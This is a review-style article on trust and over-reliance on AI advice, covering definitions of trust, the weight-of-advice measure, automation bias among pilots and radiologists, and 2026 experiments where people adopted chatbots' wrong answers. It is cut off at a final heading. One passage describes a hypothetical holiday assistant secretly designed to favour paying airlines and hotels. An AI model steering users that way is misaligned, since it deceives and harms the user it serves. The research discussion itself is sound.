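# Trust and reliance on AI advice: how over-reliance arises and how it harms users

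## What trust, reliance and over-reliance mean and how they are measured

Over-reliance on AI advice means following an automated adviser when one should not. The adviser may be a cockpit warning system, a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan, or a chatbot that answers questions about health, money and relationships. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text to produce fluent answers, and some of those answers are wrong in ways a reader cannot see. The opposite failure, under-reliance, means rejecting advice that was right. Psychologists and engineers studied both failures long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

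Researchers use these terms in different ways, which causes confusion. Some use "trust" to mean a questionnaire score, and others use it to mean accepting an answer. "Over-reliance" has two common meanings, and the same behavior may count as relying far too much under one and as exactly right under the other.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

In *Trust in Automation*, a review whose definitions researchers still use, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is the behavior that follows. They argue that trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex for its user to understand fully. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is in this position.

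Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. People take a risk only when they act on this willingness, as when a supervisor hands an important account to an employee she trusts. In the model, people act when their trust in the other party exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The same degree of trust can therefore lead someone to take a chatbot's word about a film but not about a drug dose, which is one reason a questionnaire about trust may predict behaviour badly.

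People can also rely on something they don't trust. Mayer and his co-authors describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. Similarly, a clerk may rely on software he distrusts because his employer requires it.

Mayer and his co-authors name ability, benevolence and integrity as three grounds for trusting another party. Ability is skill within a particular domain, and it does not carry over to other domains, so a good analyst may be hopeless with customers. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusting person believes that the other wants to do them good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the belief that the other keeps to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. An employee might not confess a mistake to an able and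 honest manager who has no particular attachment to them, since the manager might use the information for the company's good at the employee's expense. Mayer and his co-authors also propose, as a claim for others to test, that integrity should matter most early on, when the parties know little about each other, and that benevolence should matter more as the relationship grows. This is clearly relevant to people who talk to the same chatbot every evening for months.

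Benevolence is close to what the moral philosopher Annette Baier put at the centre of trust. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them, and defines trust as reliance on their goodwill. Because people can also rely on others' habits, fear or self-interest, Baier writes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had counted only on his routine. Similarly, customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as he can satisfy that want without giving up profit.

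In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), who work at Google, which builds such assistants, apply these ideas to AI. They reduce the grounds of trust to two. Trust in competence is the belief that an assistant can do what it is supposed to do. Trust in alignment, which combines integrity and benevolence, is the belief that the assistant is in line with the user's values and interests. Users can place both kinds of trust in the assistant and in the company that develops it. Trust is justified only if the assistant is capable and aligned, and the developer has both the skill and the motives to make it so.

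Two of their examples show why the developer needs separate treatment. In one, a company trains a medical assistant on forum posts by people without medical training, and it unintentionally produces advice that is convincing but unsafe. In the other, a user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The software works as designed, and the conflict of interest lies with the company, which gains from giving the user worse advice. Testing how well the assistant finds flights would not reveal this conflict, and only the company knows what the system optimises for.

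Some philosophers reply that people can rely on software but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill. Mayer's definition gives them some support, since it covers only parties whom the trusting person perceives as acting with a will of their own. By that definition, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. A chatbot is harder to classify than a colleague or the rain. Manzini and colleagues grant that an AI system cannot literally betray anyone, but they answer that trust in a machine can be trust in the people who made it, and that many users experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know they are talking to a machine. The second answer is enough for the study of harm, because a user who believes that an adviser cares about them, and acts on that belief, can be harmed whether or not the belief makes sense. The research literature calls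 this belief perceived benevolence; a plainer name is perceived care.

There is a good case for measuring the grounds of trust, such as ability, benevolence and integrity, separately. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post and asked them to rate it. Participants who saw the assistant as more humanlike also tended to rate it as more benevolent. After adjusting for perceived intelligence, the researchers found no reliable link between humanlikeness and ratings of either ability or integrity. A single overall trust score would have hidden this pattern. These are correlations from a brief encounter, so they cannot show that a humanlike manner makes an assistant seem caring.

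### The judge-advisor experiment and the weight of advice

To measure reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have done without the advice. They usually run a judge-advisor experiment, in which a participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees an answer from a human or machine advisor, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI and found that 20 used some version of this sequence. Four, including some that used both designs, showed the advice together with the question, which makes it impossible to see whether a participant changed their mind.

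When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that a bottle of some drink contains 40 grams of sugar, the adviser says 60, and the participant settles on 55. The participant has moved 15 of the 20 grams between the first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, 0.5 that they moved halfway to it, and 1 that they adopted it. If the advice equals the first guess, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even though the agreement may have reassured the participant.

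The weight of advice measures reliance, but not whether that reliance made the estimate more accurate. Suppose a participant estimates that a bottle holds 40 grams, is advised that it holds 60, and revises the estimate to 55. The weight of advice is 0.75 whatever the bottle holds. The revision cuts the error from 18 grams to 3 if the bottle holds 58 grams, but raises it from 1 to 14 if the bottle holds 41.

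Whether habitually giving advice a weight of 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the judge and the adviser are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimizes the average squared error is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. A judge who is typically off by 20 grams, with an adviser typically off by 10, should give the advice a weight of 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, so a participant at 0.75 relies on it slightly too little. If both are typically off by the same amount, the best weight is 0.5, and 0.75 is too much.

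### Two senses of over-reliance

That last judgement used one of the two meanings of over-reliance, in which a person gives advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. This meaning applies to a person's policy for using advice, and one can judge the policy without knowing how any particular case turned out.

The other meaning concerns single cases. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a literature review for Microsoft, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI outputs. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) defines it the same way, and defines under-reliance as not following correct advice. Appropriate reliance then means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This is a reasonable ideal but a difficult standard for real people to meet, because it requires them to know which advice is wrong, and people who knew that would have little need for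 the advice.

The two meanings of over-reliance can conflict badly. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a user working alone would be right on 60. If their mistakes are unrelated and the user cannot tell which of the adviser's answers are wrong, the user does best by always following the adviser, scoring 90. This is not over-reliance in the policy sense, but it is total over-reliance in the case-by-case sense because the user accepts all ten of the adviser's errors.

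This user does better to accept the adviser's answer even when the two disagree, because the adviser will be right on 36 of their 42 disagreements. If the user tries to avoid over-reliance by keeping their own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, they will accept seven wrong answers instead of ten, but their score will fall from 90 to 75.

Researchers have tried to repair the case-by-case measure by looking at the first answer as well. Raees and Papangelis describe three schemes, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. Here is how each one labels the user who always follows:

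| First answer | Advice | Questions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 54 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | 36 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |

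The appropriateness view leaves out cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect in them. It yields two scores. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the user switched, here 36 out of 36. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the user kept their answer, here 0 out of 6. This pair of scores is an improvement because it shows whether a user can tell good advice from bad or simply complies, but it can't show whether complying was a mistake. In the second row of the table, where the user drops a wrong answer for a right one, one scheme counts the switch as appropriate reliance and another counts it as a kind of over-reliance, so anyone comparing percentages across studies has to check which scheme each one used.

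Raees and Papangelis write that always following a highly accurate system improves performance but is not appropriate, since such users are merely complying. This is fair as a comment on skill, because these users have shown no ability to catch errors and will be helpless if the system gets worse. It is much weaker as a criticism of their choice, because someone who cannot tell good answers from bad ones can do no better than follow a system that is far better than they are.

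### When checking pays

Most people can check the advice they get, for example by looking up a dose, ringing the bank or asking a second person. But checking takes time and effort, and it sometimes fails to reveal a mistake.

Let the adviser's accuracy be *a*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer *L*, the cost of a check *k*, and the chance that a check catches an error, if there is one, *c*. A user who never checks can expect to lose (1 − *a*) × *L* on each decision. A user who checks pays *k* every time and still suffers the errors that slip past, for an expected total of *k* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*) × *L*. The second figure is lower when

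(1 − *a*) × *L* × *c* > *k*

If a wrong answer would lose the user £1,000 and a check has a 50 per cent chance of catching the error, checking an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time is worth up to £50 (0.1 × £1,000 × 0.5). At 99 per cent accuracy, it is worth up to £5. Someone who values an hour at £20 can therefore justify up to two and a half hours of checking in the first case and a quarter of an hour in the second. The user in the previous example cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so *c*, the chance of catching an error, is zero and checking is worth nothing.

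People do seem to respond to trade-offs of this kind, at least roughly. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer matters a lot to them, such as when it keeps them from sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for evidence, may therefore be partly a sensible way to save effort.

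When advice improves, people can end up acting on more wrong answers, because checking is worthwhile less often and the remaining errors are less likely to be caught. Suppose that a check costs £20 and the other figures stay as they were. The user should then check only if the adviser's accuracy is below 96 per cent. With an adviser at 95 per cent, 1,000 answers include 50 errors, and the user checks every answer but still acts on 25 wrong ones. With an adviser at 97 per cent, there are only 30 errors, but the user no longer checks and acts on all 30.

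The user still saves money overall, because spending on checks falls by £20,000 while losses from errors rise by only £5,000, which cuts the total cost from £45,000 to £30,000. This becomes a problem when one person does the checking and another bears the loss. A doctor who stops checking an improved diagnostic aid saves time, but the five additional mistakes harm patients.

The calculation also assumes that the user knows *a*. People actually use the accuracy they believe the adviser has, so their trust affects the result. Someone who believes that a 90 per cent accurate adviser is 99 per cent accurate will refuse any check that costs more than £5, even though a check is worth up to £50. This is over-reliance in the policy sense, whether or not the advice turns out to be wrong. People can also underestimate an adviser's accuracy, for instance through algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use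 an algorithm that people often show after seeing it err.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether an adviser's errors are random or biased, or whether they are concentrated in one kind of advice. The holiday assistant that favours hotels that pay it might get every departure time right, while its errors about hotels all favour those that pay. A user who checked only the departure times would find no errors and learn nothing about the reliability of the hotel advice.

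### What the experiments measure and what they miss

Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 studies of reliance in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, a paper for CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Their main criticism is that this research mostly does not reproduce realistic decisions. The smaller review by Raees and Papangelis, which covers only experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, provides some figures on this problem.

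The most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, is the accuracy of the final decision. It shows how well the person and the AI did together, but not whether the person contributed anything. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance, and only eight measured under-reliance, in which people reject good advice. Eight studies reported how often participants agreed with the AI. Agreement is especially misleading because a person who already held the same view will agree with the advice without having relied on it. Campagner and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, to separate agreement from reliance. They found alignment between clinicians and AI of up to 81 per cent, but the AI's actual influence and the appropriateness of the clinicians' reliance varied.

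The participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and about half of the papers acknowledge this as a limitation. Seven studies used a simulated AI. The choice of participants may matter because a crowd worker who accepts a wrong prediction about a stranger loses little or nothing, so *L* in the inequality above is close to zero and hardly any check is worth the effort. These experiments may well exaggerate how carelessly people would treat advice about their own savings. They could also understate carelessness, because the judge-advisor design makes participants commit to an answer before they see the advice. Hardly anyone writes down a diagnosis before asking a chatbot about a rash, so they have no answer of their own to stick to.

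Most of the studies also measure reliance in one-off interactions, so they show little about how it changes over weeks of use, when perceived benevolence should become more important according to Mayer's account. Nearly all of them use questions with one correct answer, and participants can only accept or reject the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis found that reliance on generative AI is highly underexplored for this reason. None of the three schemes in the table has a category for relying on part of a reply. For example, a chatbot's reply to a question about chest pain may contain a dozen statements, of which ten are right, one is out of date and one is dangerous, and the reader may act on four of them.

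## Pilots and radiologists who followed faulty automated aids

Pilots and doctors have followed faulty automated aids even though, unlike the crowd workers in most reliance experiments, they have a lot at stake, years of training, and usually the raw evidence in front of them. In the 1990s, after airlines had handed much of the cockpit's work to computers, psychologists working with NASA began to test whether such experts notice when a machine is wrong, and they called what they found automation bias.

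Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's recommendation without checking it, or despite better evidence against it.

### The cockpit experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the central experiment in 1999. Their participants were 80 undergraduates rather than pilots, and the cockpit was a desktop computer. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle, which took constant attention. Meanwhile, the student had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map and others whenever gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 of these events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

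Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that it could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid prompted correctly on 88 events, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong prompt on six. The average student handled this many events correctly:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
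|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains after subtracting the other scores from the total. The students without the aid saw no prompts at all.)

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events, so having the aid caused nearly all of these misses. The aid also gave six wrong prompts, which students followed 65 per cent of the time. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

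Even so, the aid raised the average score by five points, because it led the students to get about eleven more events right and about six more wrong. If they had kept behaving the same way, they would have been better off without the aid only if it had failed on more than roughly a fifth of all events, instead of 12 per cent. This calculation counts every event equally, which is fine for a task on a desktop computer but not for an aircraft, where a needless engine shutdown is much worse than a late radio call.

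The students underestimated the aid, so an exaggerated opinion of it does not explain these errors. They thought that it caught about 81 per cent of events and that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when both figures were really 94 per cent. If people based their checking on how accurate they believed an aid to be, these students should have checked too much. Although the gauges were on the same screen, every glance at them took attention away from the joystick.

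Professional pilots did no better in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

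Some people who followed faulty aids may not have realised that they had failed to check them. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that, when describing their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Such false memories are a serious problem for studies that use interviews to learn whether professionals check their aids.

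### Why people follow a faulty aid

The simplest explanation, that people follow an aid to avoid the effort of checking, fits the students' own reports badly. Skitka and her co-authors thought that most people choose whatever takes the least mental effort, and an aid that is usually right makes it attractive to skip checking. But the students with the aid found the task just as difficult as the others did and said they had tried just as hard. They also tracked no better with the joystick, as they might have if they had put saved effort into it.

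People may also treat the computer as an authority, because they tend to conform to those who seem to know better and many think computers are smarter than themselves. If so, a machine's bad advice should do more damage than a person's, but an experiment with physicians by Gaube and colleagues counts against this explanation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that humans wrote all of the advice in the experiment, and that some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whichever label it had. So at least part of what researchers call automation bias is probably a general difficulty in resisting wrong advice.

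People may also rely too much on an aid because they feel less responsible for the task. People work less hard in a group than alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing, and an aid may act as another member of the group. Skitka found that students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations are fairly strong, but the students answered the questionnaire after the task, so following the aid may well have led them to describe it as having been in charge.

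If diffused responsibility is the problem, adding a second person could help or make it worse. Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students, found no difference between 48 people working alone and 48 two-person crews. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six silent events and obeyed 3.25 of six wrong prompts. Telling them that they must verify every instruction did not reduce their errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each prompt. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. It did not reduce omission errors, which is understandable because without a prompt to check, nothing reminds even a forewarned person to look.

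Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and found that people with several tasks to do, novices and experts alike, shift their attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. This explains how the students could doubt the aid and still miss what it missed, since they were watching the moving circle. It can also explain some commission errors, because a person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is a little more hopeful, although students who had just heard automation bias explained still obeyed over 40 per cent of the wrong prompts.

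All of these accounts treat the error as a lapse. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that "complacency" often seems the natural explanation when the cause may be complex reasoning under uncertainty. Suppose a program marks nine out of ten tumours on scans. If it leaves a faint shadow unmarked, that is evidence that the shadow is harmless, and a careful reader should give it some weight. As a result, even a reader who is neither lazy nor overawed by the program will sometimes miss a tumour.

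Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial control rooms and had already argued that the job of monitoring automation is itself at fault. Engineers automate a process because a computer can run it better than a person, and then they ask the person to make sure that the computer is running it properly. Bainbridge gives several reasons why this cannot work. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has only been watching is nearly a beginner when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. And if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, Bainbridge says that an operator who must check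 its decisions as it makes them has "an impossible task".

A more reliable system may therefore need a better-trained operator, since the operator gets so little practice. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, similarly worries that if AI models rarely make errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. But the half-hour limit cannot fully explain these misses, because Skitka's students had events to deal with about every 40 seconds, in trials of eight minutes, and still missed what the aid missed.

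### Radiologists and physicians

Radiologists make a decision on every scan, so boredom should matter less for them than for operators in a control room. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

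When the suggestion was right, all groups of radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20 per cent for inexperienced readers, 25 per cent for moderately experienced ones and 46 per cent for very experienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, and in a clinic such errors could send healthy women for further tests.

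These numbers need careful interpretation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions at the start served to establish its credibility. A real aid that was wrong on 30 per cent of cases would be very poor. The averages imply that inexperienced readers got about 62 per cent of the 40 test images right and very experienced readers about 71 per cent, while copying every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. The inexperienced readers accepted most of the bad suggestions but also departed from about a fifth of the good ones, so they over-relied and under-relied on the aid in the same session.

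Chatbots give physicians a different kind of aid because they can support a diagnosis with a fluent written argument. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of aid in a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 physicians and inserted deliberate errors into three of the six for the other 22.

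Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors must have lowered the second group's diagnostic accuracy by nearly 29 points on the other three cases, to about 62 per cent. Using the chatbot was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted it.

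*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a remedy. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The colour of the light came from the average rating of three other language models, so the physicians may have done better because a second automated aid correctly judged the first, rather than because they became better at spotting errors themselves.

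People sometimes act on an error even after noticing it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. When the estimate was wrong but the trainee had still chosen the correct category, the trainee changed the patient's management to match the estimate in 19.4 per cent of cases. Inattention cannot easily explain this, because the trainees had read these images correctly. Experience with an aid's mistakes may not stop people from following it either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 223 physicians treat fictional patients whom an AI had classed as more or less responsive to a new drug, and told them after each decision whether the patient had recovered. The physicians often kept following a wrong classification even though the recoveries contradicted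 it.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of patients whose electrocardiograms a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

### Which errors come from the aid

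A doctor who gives a wrong answer after bad advice might have given it anyway, particularly if the case is hard. Neither the mammography experiment nor the Pakistani trial can show how often this happens, because everyone in them had access to some advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) also measured how clinicians did without AI. On cases that the AI got wrong, they were right 63 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. So of the 47 errors that clinicians with the AI made per 100 such cases, about 37 would have been expected without any aid.

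That is a much smaller effect than the drop from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced mammogram readers. A drop that large, in the direction people already suspected, is a reason to check whether the study had a control group. When the AI withheld its less certain predictions, accuracy on the same cases recovered to 62 per cent, although clinicians then missed more conditions that were present.

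Experience again made some difference. Physicians' scores in that study fell from 64 to 58 per cent and other clinicians' from 68 to 45, though the groups were small and the estimates are rough. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of X-rays before and after AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4.

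Advice can also do net harm even when it rarely changes experts' judgements. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25 per cent threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. Those changes corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

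### Accountability and average performance

In comments published by Medical Xpress (2023), Dratsch said that making users feel accountable for their decisions could help reduce automation bias. The evidence from pilots is mixed. When Mosier and her co-authors imposed accountability on some pilots, it had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people more careful, or people who are already careful may be more likely to feel accountable.

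Accountability can even increase over-reliance, depending on what people expect to answer for. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who depart from an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who fears losing a lawsuit more than making a misdiagnosis then has a reason to follow the AI, even when the scan suggests it is wrong.

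Whether aids help on average depends on the aid. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites a population-scale study of older programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. On a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the score was 0.871 with the aid and 0.919 without it. Recent systems have done much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI assistance raised pathologists' accuracy, and they adopted a harmful AI error in only 0.2 per cent of observations. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a study of 68 students in which those with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without.

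Trials with qualified physicians suggest a different problem, which is that physicians reject good advice from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several of these trials, including one by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Where the AI alone scores higher, physicians would do better by copying all of its answers, including the wrong ones, so they must lose more by rejecting its good answers than they gain by correcting its bad ones. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in a BMJ journal, accepts that on complex reasoning tasks AI can outperform people who have access to it, but cautions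 that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

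## Experiments in which the AI's answers were wrong

Most people who consult a chatbot have no medical training and no instruments to check its answers against. In 2026, three research teams released experiments in which ordinary people received AI answers that the teams knew were wrong. Whether participants who followed those answers were over-relying on the AI in the policy sense, or were just unlucky, depends on what they had reason to believe about it.

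### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people who don't know an answer still decline to give one when an AI answer is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in "Asterix and Obelix". They chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mostly on text tends to make up answers about them. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Its answers to the pirate ship question included a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, but the right answer was a sea monster or a griffin.

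In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 6 per cent. The live model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the three later experiments, when no money was at stake, participants were right on 27.5 per cent of questions without the AI and 9.2 per cent with it. So on about 18 questions in every 100, people with the AI must have given up a right answer that they knew or would have guessed, rather than just replacing "I don't know" with a wrong one. Average confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

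A score of 9.2 per cent is roughly what a participant would get by copying. The researchers marked one of the 18 recorded answers as acceptable (a green turtle) and another as partly acceptable (a football kit in white with dark blue trim, where "white" was enough). A participant who copied every answer would therefore score between 6 and 11 per cent.

The later experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. The researchers expected payment to make people say "I don't know" more often, but with a smaller increase among those with the AI. In the experiment that reminded people of the rule at every question, payment raised the share of declined questions from 32 to 41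 per cent without the AI and from 2 to 8 per cent with it. These increases are similar, so the prediction of a smaller effect with the AI failed.

Payment made people use the AI less. They consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16 per cent right instead of 11. But they still answered far too often. Under the payment rule, these averages work out to a loss of about 36 cents per person over the six questions with the AI, compared with 3 cents without it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, as it often does in a search engine, and people declined to answer just as rarely.

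These experiments do not show how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use. When the researchers tested newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) on the questions, the models often answered correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one, about a character's car. The experiments also do not show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" if the AI were usually right. They probably would, since the participants could not tell a good model from a bad one, but they would then mostly give correct answers instead.

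### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. The paper distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

They tested the idea with seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which are designed to bring a wrong answer to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong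 answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

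The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points across all puzzles, including those where people never opened the chat. If people who ignored the chatbot did as well as they would have without one, then for every 100 times someone consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, about 27 right answers were lost. In roughly 53 more of those 100 cases, people gave the chatbot's wrong answer but would probably have been wrong anyway.

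The way surrender is counted has a similar problem. When a participant consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Across the three studies, 73 per cent of these cases were surrender and 20 per cent were offloading. In the rest, participants rejected the answer but were still wrong. The measure can't show how much anyone scrutinised the answer, because a participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counts the same as one who copied the answer at once.

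The second study gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. This lowered accuracy without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent but did not make people consult the chatbot more often. Under time pressure, participants who used the chatbot at least twice scored 71.3 per cent when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 80.0 and 20.4 per cent with unlimited time. People in a hurry therefore did much better with a correct chatbot than with none, but much worse with a wrong one.

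### Why feedback matters

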